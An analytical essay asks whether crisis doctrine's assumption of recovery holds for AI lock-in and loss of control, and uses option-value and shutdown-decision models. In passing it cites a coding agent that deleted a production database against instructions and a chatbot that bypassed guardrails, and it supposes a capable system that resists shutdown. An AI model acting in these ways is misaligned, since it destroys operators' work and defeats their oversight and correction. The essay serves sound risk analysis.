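# Recoverability assumptions in crisis management and irreversible AI outcomes

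## What crisis doctrine means by recovery, and which AI outcomes might not allow it

Crisis management is the work that governments, companies and other organisations do before, during and after events that threaten serious harm, such as floods, epidemics, bank failures and cyberattacks. Most countries have a crisis doctrine, a body of laws, handbooks and standards that assigns responsibilities and sets the order of steps. That order varies little between fields. Responders contain the damage, remove its source if they can, and then restore ordinary life or something close enough to it.

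Doctrine of this kind rests on a recoverability assumption, the premise that people can regain an acceptable state after a crisis, whether the earlier state or an equivalent one. Planners rarely state this assumption because it is so safe for events like floods and power cuts. It should be stated for AI, because researchers have described ways in which an AI-related shock could leave behind a technical system that nobody can feasibly remove, a government or company that nobody can dislodge, or AI systems that nobody controls any longer. Such an outcome is irreversible if the people living in it have no realistic way to leave it. Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of these outcomes is. Whether existing doctrine would cope with them is a separate question, which depends largely on what the doctrine assumes.

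### The crisis cycle

Handbooks usually draw crisis management as a loop. Prevention and preparation come before an emergency, response and recovery follow it, and the lessons inform the next round of prevention. The loop in the UK government's *Amber Book* (2025), the manual for running a national emergency from Whitehall, has eight stages because it adds separate steps for spotting new risks, assessing them and checking that the plans would work. Response deals with the immediate effects of an emergency and, according to the government's *National recovery guidance*, often lasts only hours or days. Recovery takes longer and covers everything after the acute response. It includes restoration, which means bringing back the services, institutions or conditions that existed before, as well as rebuilding and adaptation.

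The *Amber Book* applies to every type of crisis, malicious or accidental, at home or abroad. Its "invariant" objectives are protecting life, keeping activity going, restoring disrupted services and, where necessary, looking after British interests and nationals overseas. Restoration is therefore an aim in every crisis that the British state expects to face. In the appendices' aide-memoire for officials at the centre, the purpose of a response is to manage the consequences, regain control and support "a return to normality".

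British doctrine also sorts crises by how they unfold. In the acute phase, ministers take urgent decisions to regain control. The enduring phase begins once the situation is stable and under interim control, although the harm continues to erode the economy or people's way of life. Ordinary policy then replaces emergency measures. COVID-19 had both phases, with each new variant pushing the government back towards urgent decisions. A rolling crisis calms down and flares up again, either because circumstances change or because nobody has dealt with the root cause. The handbook's example is a long industrial dispute.

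COBR, the set of Cabinet Office meetings and teams that coordinates the acute response, should typically run for no more than three or four weeks, because a longer activation reduces the government's capacity to handle a second crisis. Before officials stand it down at the end of the acute phase, the UK government wants them to consider whether they have met their objectives, whether they have contained the situation with no significant risk of imminent resurgence, and whether suitable structures exist for what comes next.

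The British tests require containment, which means stopping a harm from spreading or growing, and a reasonable forecast about resurgence. They do not require neutralisation, which means removing the source of the harm so that responders can safely lift the containment. This is sensible for most hazards. Floodwater, for example, recedes whether or not anybody removes its source, but the tests are weaker for a source that can stay hidden and inactive.

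People who defend computer networks have dealt with sources of that kind for decades, and their doctrine is stricter. The best-known guide to cyber incidents is SP 800-61, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition had a four-part loop: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that loop in the new edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, but incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore spreads the work over six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), and staff are supposed to share lessons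 as they find them instead of waiting until the end.

The revision keeps the main technical steps. Containment is followed by eradication, the cyber term for neutralisation, in which staff delete the malware, disable the breached accounts, and find and fix every vulnerability that the attacker used. Then they restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to check the backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to remedy the root causes before returning a restored system to service. If the attacker is very sophisticated and the defenders have not worked out everything the attacker did, they may have to replace the hardware. All of these steps depend on finding a known-good state, meaning a copy, condition or institution that people trust to be undamaged and from which restoration can start.

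China sets out its doctrine in a statute, the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), which covers four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling and rescue, and rehabilitation and reconstruction. A county government that can neither eliminate a serious harm nor control it must report to the level above, and escalation can continue up to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Some smaller provisions show that the drafters expected ordinary legal life to pause and then resume. Officials who requisition someone's vehicle or building must return it promptly after use, and legal time limits can be suspended if emergency measures prevent a case from going ahead.

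China's original 2007 law, which the National People's Congress (2015) posted in English as *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China*, requires the responsible government to end emergency measures once the threat and the damage are under control or gone, while taking steps against secondary incidents and recurrence. As in Britain, the threat and the damage only need to be under control for the emergency to end. The law's revision illustrates the learning stage. According to NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024), legislators put the revision on a special plan in April 2020 to repair weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed in public-health legislation. The new text took effect more than four years later, on 1 November 2024 (China Daily, 2024). Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that authorities have used the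 four phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public-health incidents, and that a national standards committee has since adapted them for generative AI.

Two other fields follow the same order with different tools. In bank resolution, a public authority takes over a failing bank, often during a weekend, keeps deposits and payments running, and sells or winds down the rest. In pandemic containment, health authorities use isolation, contact tracing and quarantine to push the number of people each case infects below one, so that the chains of transmission die out. If that fails, they fall back on slowing the spread and treating the sick.

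### When the old normal does not come back

Crisis doctrine accepts that recovery may leave lasting changes. A resolved bank usually disappears, though depositors get the service back. A virus that escapes containment may circulate permanently. The UK government's *Recovery*, a guide for local authorities, gives "a return to normality" a modest administrative meaning, which is that extra demand on public services has fallen to its level before the incident. It immediately adds that the incident is likely to create a new "normality". The Amber Book's routes out of an acute crisis include one that appears permanent, in which the Prime Minister sets up new Cabinet committees because the old structures cannot handle the workload.

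There is still a recoverability assumption to test, even though planners readily give up the old state. They assume throughout that some public authority will be able to decide what the next state should be, and to change that decision later if it turns out badly. A town that moves its houses off the flood plain has recovered in this sense, even though it has not returned to its old state.

Two kinds of irreversibility need separating, because ordinary speech does not distinguish them. Crises cause many losses that nobody can undo, above all deaths. Crisis doctrine has always allowed for such losses, and it puts the protection of life first partly because no later stage can reverse a death. Regulators use the word "irreversible" in this sense too. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a provider has two days to report an incident that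 causes "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure". The rule makes sense only if there is a regulator to read the report and act on it.

Losing the ability to correct course is distinct from the damage a disaster does, and it could happen with very few deaths or none. A disaster could also kill millions and still leave the survivors able to choose, rebuild and prepare better. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and physicists call a system "hysteretic" if it doesn't return to its old state when the cause of a change goes away. Crisis handbooks have many terms for damage but few for either of these ideas.

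### Five premises behind recovery

Recovery, as these texts describe it, works only if certain conditions hold during and after the crisis. Planners mostly leave these conditions unstated, so the following list is inferred from the steps they prescribe.

1. A responder survives with authority. Some person or body can still take decisions that others will carry out. The British government does plan for threats to this premise: the Cabinet Office has one plan for moving crisis management if the main site fails, and a Continuity of Government plan for emergencies that endanger the government's decision-making authority itself.
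2. Someone can stop the source. Water recedes, a virus runs out of people to infect, technicians delete malware. If stopping the source takes a while, containment buys the time.
3. A known-good state exists. There are clean backups, intact archives, honest courts, people who remember how to do the job by hand.
4. Delay raises the cost but leaves recovery possible. Defenders sometimes let an intruder roam inside a sealed-off copy of the network in order to study the intrusion. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, since the attacker may gain more access or reach more systems. The penalty they describe is a bigger clean-up.
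5. Responders can use the lessons next time. The Cabinet Office reviews the Amber Book every five years and after any novel crisis. NIST's guidance proceeds on the basis that another incident is inevitable, which is a gloomy thought, though it does take for granted an organisation that gets through the present one.

Doctrine has fallbacks for some of these premises, such as another site if the command centre fails, or new hardware if nobody trusts the backups. It is hard to see any fallback for the premises about delay and lessons except acting earlier, on worse evidence. That shifts effort towards the early phases of the crisis cycle. Zhang and colleagues, whose proposals concern the phases before an AI emergency, compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

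The premises also depend on each other. A clean backup is of no use to an operator who has lost authority over the machines, and a surviving government with full legal powers can achieve little if every option shuts down something people need to stay alive.

### Three outcomes that might not allow recovery

An entrenched system is an AI system, or a whole layer of such systems, that has become too disruptive to remove because hospitals, payment networks, tax offices or armies no longer work without it. Entrenchment is the process by which removal gets steadily harder, and lock-in is its end point. No stage of this process need look like an emergency. The Amber Book has a category for slow crises, the "rising tide", but it covers lead times of days, weeks or months. A dependence that builds up over ten years would offer no obvious moment to call a COBR meeting. When the system does cause harm,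 it will also be the service that everyone wants restored.

An entrenched actor is a person, party, company or state that uses AI to hold power which nobody else can take away. The AI may be working exactly as its owner wants. The problem is that the responder has either lost authority to this actor or is this actor. British emergency law is vulnerable to this problem. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after seven days unless each House of Parliament approves them, and the initial set expires after 30 days in any case. No government has ever used the powers. These limits are a good safeguard if Parliament is free to vote against renewal. The Amber Book also assigns every national crisis to a lead government department, and an entrenched actor may well control that department.

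In a permanent loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can regain it. Ministers may still sign orders, but the orders have no effect on the AI systems. A clean copy of an earlier, well-behaved model may exist, but restoring from it works only if whoever holds the copy can take over the computers running the current systems.

| Premise | Entrenched system | Entrenched actor | Permanent loss of control |
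|---|---|---|---|
| A responder survives with authority | Mostly holds, at least on paper | Breaks | Breaks in effect, even if offices and titles survive |
| Someone can stop the source | Breaks, because stopping it also stops essential services | Breaks for everyone except the actor | Breaks |
| A known-good state exists | Erodes as skills, staff and older tools disappear | Erodes; courts and elections may survive in name only | May hold, but responders cannot put it to use |
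| Delay leaves recovery possible | Breaks slowly | Breaks once rivals lose the means to resist | Breaks, perhaps quickly |
| Lessons are usable next time | Holds for other systems and other countries | Breaks for the people under the actor's rule | Breaks, unless the loss is local |

The entries are judgements about each outcome in its pure form, and real cases would be less clear-cut. For instance, an entrenched actor might depend on an entrenched system and lose power when that system fails.

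The premise about delay fails in all three columns by definition. If people cannot leave a state, there was a last moment when they could still have avoided or escaped it, and no later effort can get them out. Delay makes recovery harder in an ordinary crisis, but here it may make recovery impossible. People may also not recognise that last moment as it passes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe loss of control as potentially a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say, especially in advance, when control is lost.

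### What the definitions of loss of control say about getting it back

Loss of control is the only one of the three outcomes for which official definitions exist, and they disagree about whether recovery is possible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". Some experts whose views it covers think such scenarios are implausible, while others believe that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are possible. The previous year's edition used a vaguer test, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether a scenario would count if recovery were very difficult but feasible. The 2026 definition includes such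 scenarios.

However, the clearer wording uses one term for two situations that call for different plans. If regaining control is extremely costly, the ordinary doctrine still applies, and responders must find the money, people and political will. If it is impossible, most of the cycle cannot be carried out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of incidents on this distinction. A footnote adds that the impossible cases would vary in severity and need not involve extinction or even catastrophe, but would stay locked in indefinitely.

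The 2026 report is also limited mainly to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight. It distinguishes this from *passive* loss of control, in which people adopt AI so widely and rely on it so heavily that human control gradually erodes. Passive loss of control is close to an entrenched system. An entrenched actor falls entirely outside the definition of loss of control because the AI is under someone's control.

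The EU's definition has a lower threshold. It appears in the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the Code defines loss of control as the dangers that arise once people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It does not specify whether they can regain that ability. Stix and colleagues therefore read the Code as not implying irreversibility, and they note that a literal reading would cover things that have already happened, such as a coding agent wiping a company's production database after being told to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant this. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one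 with a significant impact on the EU market, and the deletion of one database does not have such an impact.

The broad version is useful to regulators because it lets them catch failures while they are still small. It is less useful to someone deciding whether a recovery plan is worth writing, because the same label covers both a few hours of inconvenience and the end of human government.

Other definitions draw more directly on the premises of crisis doctrine. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe a state in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or "revert the system to a previous safe state". This safe state is the known-good state of cyber doctrine. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which quotes the passage, treats loss of control as a matter of degree in both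 severity and duration, and concedes that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails is technically an instance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds a case that the others tend to miss, in which AI causes enough disruption that humans lose control without any AI gaining it. Responders could then find extensive damage but no source to neutralise.

The most systematic attempt to sort all this out is the one by Stix and colleagues. They propose two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the event's "harm trajectory", which includes both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process that it has already set off. On these scales they mark out three degrees:

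- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, and relatively easy containment.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage, and containment that is difficult and perhaps very costly but possible.
- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate a cost in dollars. Economic cost is the proxy for both scales. A scenario's score is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is a score of 62, or about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a US national risk assessment. Eight of the 12 scenarios were classed as Bounded, and the other four, which all end in human extinction, as Strict. None was classed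 as Deviation, which is the main reason given for not counting everyday AI failures as loss of control.

The paper classes most scenarios as Bounded, meaning that someone can contain them, but this gives crisis planners only limited reassurance because the same cost estimate is used for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal of the paper's graph, and the second scale adds no information. The paper acknowledges this and argues that the two measures are roughly equivalent for the scenarios it covers. They would not be equivalent for entrenchment. A regime that used AI to make itself irremovable while the economy grew would do little measurable economic damage and might last for centuries. The method does not handle such a case well, and the paper leaves human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain.

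Stopping a harm is also different from undoing it. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm trajectory to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence therefore measures containment and neutralisation, not restoration. Suppose a company switches off a faulty AI system within the hour, two years after dismissing everyone who knew how to do the work without it. The event would be trivial on the persistence scale, but the company would have no earlier way of working to return to.

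## Theory of decisions and systems when a loss cannot be undone

A company that replaces its staff with an AI system could keep a few of the old employees for a year or two in case it needs to go back. If the system works, the company will have paid their salaries for nothing. In the 1970s, economists began to work out what such a precaution is worth by asking how much a government should give up to avoid an irreversible decision. The same reasoning applies to deploying an AI system and, with some changes, to switching one off.

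### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the classic analysis in 1974. In their example, retold by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), an authority must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging before it knows how much either use is worth. It can keep the forest now and still allow logging later, but it cannot get the forest back once it has been logged. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

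A two-period example illustrates the argument. An agency is considering an AI system that earns 10 in each period if all goes well. The system has a 20% chance of proving harmful in the second period, in which case it costs 60 unless the agency withdraws it. The agency learns at the start of that period whether the system is harmful.

| Choice | First period | Second period if harmless (80%) | Second period if harmful (20%) | Expected total |
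|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, withdrawal possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The agency should deploy at once if it can withdraw the system later. Otherwise it should wait, because waiting gives up a certain gain of 10 in the first period but avoids a 20% chance of losing 60, which is an expected loss of 12.

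An analyst who forgets that the agency will learn something will wrongly recommend deploying now. The system loses 4 on average in the second period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60), so the analyst concludes that nobody would want to start it then and compares only deploying now, worth 6, with never deploying, worth nothing. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages in this way make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, have made this mistake.

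Fisher's paper gives the general formula. Let B₂(1) be the second-period benefit with the project and B₂(0) the benefit without it, and let E stand for the expected value. Then:

option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

The first term is what the agency can expect if it learns the facts before picking the better course, and the second is what it can expect if it has to pick in advance, knowing only the averages. In the example these are 8 and 0, so the option value is 8. It can never be negative, because someone with extra information can always ignore it. Fisher also shows that this is the same quantity investment theorists calculate when a firm can postpone building a factory whose cost it could not recover.

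Real agencies may not know whether withdrawal would work. If it works with probability r, deploying now is worth 6 + 12r, which is better than waiting if r is above one in six, so even a rather poor recovery plan is good enough here. But if the possible harm is 600 instead of 60, deploying now is better only if r is above about 92%. The recoverability assumption therefore needs much stronger evidence as the possible harm grows.

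All this depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time, whether or not anyone develops the land. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise treats the chance to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Some faults in AI systems may show up only once many people use them. If deployment is the only way to find out, an agency that waits learns nothing, and its choice really is between 6 and 0.

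A trial could then be a good compromise. Suppose the agency deploys at a tenth of full scale and cannot withdraw even that. It earns 1 in the first period, moves to full scale if the system is harmless, and loses 6 if it is harmful. The expected total is 7.8, almost as good as waiting for free information. But this assumes that a trial one tenth the size does one tenth of the harm, which is plausible for faulty software that assesses benefit claims and much less so for a system that can copy itself to other computers.

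The theory is also better supported for all-or-nothing choices than for choices of scale, where economists have disagreed about how often irreversibility favours holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that this effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. The effect fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

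### When to shut down on a suspicion

In a crisis, the operators of a running system have to decide whether to shut it down before they know that anything is wrong. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that it has started doing something dangerous. Shutting it down causes a loss of 10, and failing to contain the harm causes a loss of 1,000. If the suspicion is correct, shutting down now contains the harm 90% of the time, but waiting until they are certain lowers that to 50%.

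Suppose a shutdown does 10 units of harm, a failure of containment does 1,000, and the danger has a 5% chance of being real. If operators act now, they incur the harm of the shutdown whether or not the danger is real, and containment still has a 10% chance of failing if it is. The expected harm is 10 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 15. If they wait, they shut down only if the danger is real, but containment then has a 50% chance of failing, so the expected harm is 0.05 × (10 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 25.5. Acting now is better with these numbers, but waiting would be better if a containment failure did sufficiently less harm or a shutdown did sufficiently more.

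| Cost of shutdown | Loss if containment fails | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 105 | 30 |

Algebra gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of shutdown, L the loss, and a and b the chances of containing the harm now and later. Acting now is better if

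(1 − p) × C < p × (a − b) × L

The left side is the expected cost of a false alarm. The right side is the loss the operators can expect to avoid by acting early. With the numbers above, acting early is the better choice if the loss is more than 47.5 times the cost of shutdown.

The term (a − b) measures how much delay reduces the chance of containment. Crisis doctrine generally assumes that delay makes recovery more expensive but still possible. This amounts to assuming that (a − b) is small or that the loss is bearable, and either assumption favors gathering more evidence before acting. If a and b are equal, waiting is better no matter how large the loss is.

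Nineteen out of 20 early shutdowns in this example are false alarms. The calculation includes the losses they cause directly but not their effect on staff. After a dozen false alarms, staff may be slow to carry out the next shutdown, which would lower a, the benefit of acting early. The values of a and b are also the hardest to estimate, because they depend on what the system does while its operators deliberate.

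The last row of the table matters most for an entrenched system. As hospitals and payment networks come to depend on a system, the cost of switching it off might rise from 10 to 100. The operators are then right to wait, although the system is as dangerous as before. If they made a mistake, it was letting that cost rise. For a loss of 1,000, the best choice has an expected cost of 30 if shutdown costs 100 and 15 if it costs 10. Keeping the shutdown cost at 10 is therefore worth 15 each time such an alarm goes off, and an organisation can compare that figure with the cost of keeping manual procedures and spare staff.

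### States with no exit

A society faces the same dangers year after year, so a calculation about one alarm can understate the problem. Probability theorists model repeated risks as movements between states, with a given chance of each move in each year. An absorbing state, such as extinction, can be entered but never left. If the chance of entering such a state is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of avoiding it for 500 years is below 1%.

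The long-run outcome is very different if recovery is possible. If the yearly risk is still 1% but a society in the bad state has a 10% chance of recovering each year, it will spend about 91% of its time in the good state over the long run. If better crisis management doubles the chance of recovery to 20%, that share rises to 95%. A society cannot recover from an absorbing state, so it can only reduce the risk of entering one.

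There is no sharp break between the two cases. If the yearly chance of recovery is 0.1%, the society can recover in theory, but it will typically take about a thousand years to do so and will spend only 9% of its time in the good state. For the people living there, there would be little practical difference between this and an absorbing state.

The 37% figure also assumes that the risk is constant. If it started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the chance of never entering the absorbing state would be about 82%. A dangerous period can be survived if it is short enough, which is the main reply to the argument that the arithmetic makes disaster inevitable.

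### Systems that stay changed after the pressure eases

Hysteresis, in which a change outlasts its cause, is a familiar problem in ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability from resilience, which people often confuse. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a more stable system returns faster. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance and keep the same basic relationships. The forests of eastern Canada are unstable but resilient. Every few decades an insect called the spruce budworm multiplies and kills most of the mature balsam fir, yet fir, spruce, birch and budworm have all persisted through six outbreaks since the early 1700s.

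Holling used the term "domain of attraction" for the range of conditions from which a system returns to the same equilibrium. A system pushed outside that range settles into a different pattern and stays there after the push ends. This seems to have happened to fish populations in the Great Lakes. Before 1930, boats fished heavily for sturgeon, herring and whitefish in several of the lakes until the populations collapsed. Fishing then eased, but none of the populations showed signs of returning to their old levels. Pollution cannot be the whole explanation, because the herring in Lake Erie collapsed in the early 1920s, before the water got much worse.

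The collapse of Lake Michigan's trout came with even less warning. Catches fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then fell almost to nothing by the 1950s. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasite that reached the lake after a canal was built, although there were very few lampreys at the time. Holling argues that decades of fishing had already used up the population's resilience without obvious symptoms, and that some other shock would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not. Good results are therefore poor evidence of a safety margin, because they can continue until shortly before a collapse.

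Grazing land in the western United States shows why neutralisation may not lead to restoration. Cattle ate the grass, which let shrubs and trees spread. A 17-year experiment found that once the trees were big and dense enough to take most of the moisture, removing the cattle was not enough to bring the grass back, and the trees had to be removed as well.

Holling concedes that these examples are a biased sample, and that some badly disturbed systems have recovered completely. Most of those were open systems, where species returned from elsewhere. This matters for AI because a company or country that has lost a skill can usually hire people from another one, but if the whole world loses the skill, there is nobody left to hire.

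Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modelled lakes that receive too much phosphorus from farms and sewage, which feeds algae and turns clear water murky. In a simplified form, the equation is:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and a is the amount flowing in (these letters have nothing to do with the shutdown rule). The term bx is the phosphorus that washes out or settles. The last term is the phosphorus that the mud releases back into the water. It is small in a clear lake and rises steeply as the lake becomes murky. What happens after managers cut the inflow depends on b:

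- If b is above about 0.65, the lake is reversible and clears as the inflow falls.
- If b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake is hysteretic. With b at 0.52, for example, a clear lake turns murky once the inflow passes 0.074, and it clears again only if the inflow falls below 0.020, roughly a quarter of the level that tipped it.
- If b is 0.5 or lower, the lake is irreversible in the sense that the mud keeps it murky even with no inflow at all.

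Shagawa Lake in Minnesota shows how slowly a lake can recover. Jacqui Meyers, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, reports that a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80%, but that the lack of oxygen in the water had not reversed by 1981 because of phosphorus in the sediment. Slides from a lecture at the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe phosphorus in sediment as a slow variable whose buildup makes the clear state less resilient and the murky state more resilient.

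"Irreversible" in this model means only that managers cannot restore the lake by cutting the inflow, though they may have other tools. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, Carpenter says that this type of damage is not reversible without "substantial changes in soil management", so recovery depends partly on what farmers are willing to do. Whether people can leave a bad state often depends on which remedies they consider realistic.

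The comparison with AI is an analogy, and nobody has estimated the equivalent of b for a society. That equivalent would include anything that pulls people back towards the old arrangements, such as workers who remember them or rival suppliers. The mud would correspond to self-reinforcing dependence, where each office that adopts a system makes it harder for other offices nearby to do without it. Only historical data can show whether economies and political regimes behave like Shagawa Lake or recover more easily.

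### Learning when the first failure may be the last

Lake managers can learn from other lakes, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that humanity will have no comparable cases to learn from when it faces the worst dangers. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent and terrible form of civilisation would be an example of the second outcome.

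Bostrom separates endurable disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple those affected. The classification depends on whose point of view one takes. A decade-long regime like that of the Nazis would be endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the people it persecuted. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for the prisoner. An entrenched actor can therefore create an irreversible outcome for the people under its power without ruling the world.

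People developed their safety habits through trial and error. They have lived through many epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents, and each time the survivors changed their rules and institutions. Bostrom describes this reactive approach as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. It cannot work for an existential disaster, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson. People would have to anticipate such a disaster, act before one had ever happened, and accept the economic costs and moral drawbacks of doing so.

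This is hard to dispute logically, and it means responders cannot assume they will be able to use the lessons next time. A long run of safe years is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1% a year, there would still be a 37% chance of a century without disaster, so a safe century does not rule out a risk of that size.

People can still learn something about such risks in advance. Bostrom notes in a footnote that small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, although most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Calculation can also help. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not settle that question by trial and error, because the test itself might have started the fire. Such a fire later turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom counts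 it as an existential risk at the time because people have to decide based on what they know.

Small AI incidents might help predict large failures, as small meteors help predict large impacts. This will work if the causes are the same and only the scale differs, but not if a more capable system fails in a new way, for instance by resisting being switched off when a weaker one could not.

### Every act is irreversible in some respect

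Sunstein argues that environmental laws and treaties that refer to irreversibility rely on an idea too vague to guide anyone. Every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else, and if a government delays an oil project by five years, the oil will not be available when it would have been.

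Irreversibility alone does not justify special caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it is too minor to need a policy. Sunstein draws a comparison with American courts, where a judge asked for an emergency order looks for harm that is both irreparable and serious.

Sunstein keeps two narrower meanings of irreversibility. To economists, a decision is irreversible if it uses up something that nobody can recover, along with the chance to act on later information. The other meaning comes from environmental ethics. People who mourn an extinct species mean that they have lost something unique, which they never valued on the same scale as money. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable but adds that this does not make what was lost infinitely valuable.

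Both meanings are useful for analysing AI. Option value suits deployment decisions, where the gains and losses are mostly of the same kind. The end of self-government is more like the extinction of a species, and entering it in a table as a loss of 1,000 leaves out part of what people object to. The calculation can still show which assumptions favour early action, but not how much self-government is worth.

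It also helps to treat reversibility as a matter of degree. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, proposes asking how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it, and how far they could reverse it if they tried. An entrenched government might not fade without support, and might also withstand attempts to remove it. This is a much more specific concern than the fact that the past can't be changed.

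### Precaution has irreversible costs too

Sunstein's other criticism, that there may be irreversible losses on every side of a decision, is harder to answer. The judge Richard Posner argued that early cuts in greenhouse gases buy an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost. But the money spent on those cuts cannot be recovered either, and a country that burns less coal may build nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks. Some economists have concluded from the same theory that governments should invest less while they wait for better information. Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, accepted that it is not clear in the abstract whether the argument favors investing early or waiting. Sunstein thinks the likely damage from climate change does justify the investment, but he bases this on the evidence about climate rather than on the irreversibility of the losses on one side.

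Emergency shutdowns can also cause irreversible losses. A patient may die because a hospital's computers are off, or because a useful medical system arrived two years late. Powers that a government takes to switch off AI systems could outlast the emergency and help entrench that government. Delay can also mean missing an opportunity that does not return.

The best reply is to apply the test to the precautions as well. A pause that lapses after 30 days gives up fewer options than a ban with no end date, and switching off a model gives up fewer than deleting every copy of it. Operators can usually restart a system that they shut down and later find harmless, but they may not get another chance to stop a dangerous one that they leave running. This asymmetry disappears if the shutdown itself kills people or if nobody can restart the services that depended on the system. The case for early action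 is therefore strongest where shutdown is brief, well rehearsed and does little harm.

### Large enough losses can justify anything

Awkwardly, the shutdown rule can favour early shutdown even when the suspicion is tiny. If the suspicion is 0.1% instead of 5%, with everything else as in the original example, early shutdown is still the better choice when the loss is above about 25,000. For a suspicion of one in a million, a loss of 25 million is enough. Anyone can therefore justify early shutdown by assuming a large enough loss, and no one can check a figure for the end of civilisation. The book chapter *Democratising Risk*, which criticises the dominant school of thought about human extinction, asks how researchers can make sure that the catastrophes they study "are not misused to justify dangerous actions".

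Part of the answer is in the rule itself, which multiplies the loss by (a − b), the increase in the chance of containment from acting early. If acting early does not raise that chance, no loss is large enough to justify it, so people who want drastic measures have to show that the measures would work.

Anyone who counts the remote catastrophes that a measure might prevent also has to count those it might cause. An emergency shutdown, for example, might set off a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent, perhaps because a rival state mistakes it for an attack. With the original numbers, early action becomes the worse choice once the chance of this is just over 2%, however large the disasters are.

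Neither reply is a reason to ignore very large losses. Sunstein (2006) argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should matter, even when it is unlikely, and that politicians tend to put off precautions that have immediate costs but won't bring benefits until much later. Bostrom takes a moderate position on this kind of uncertainty, saying that people should act on their best current estimate of the risk and that stronger versions of the precautionary principle can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

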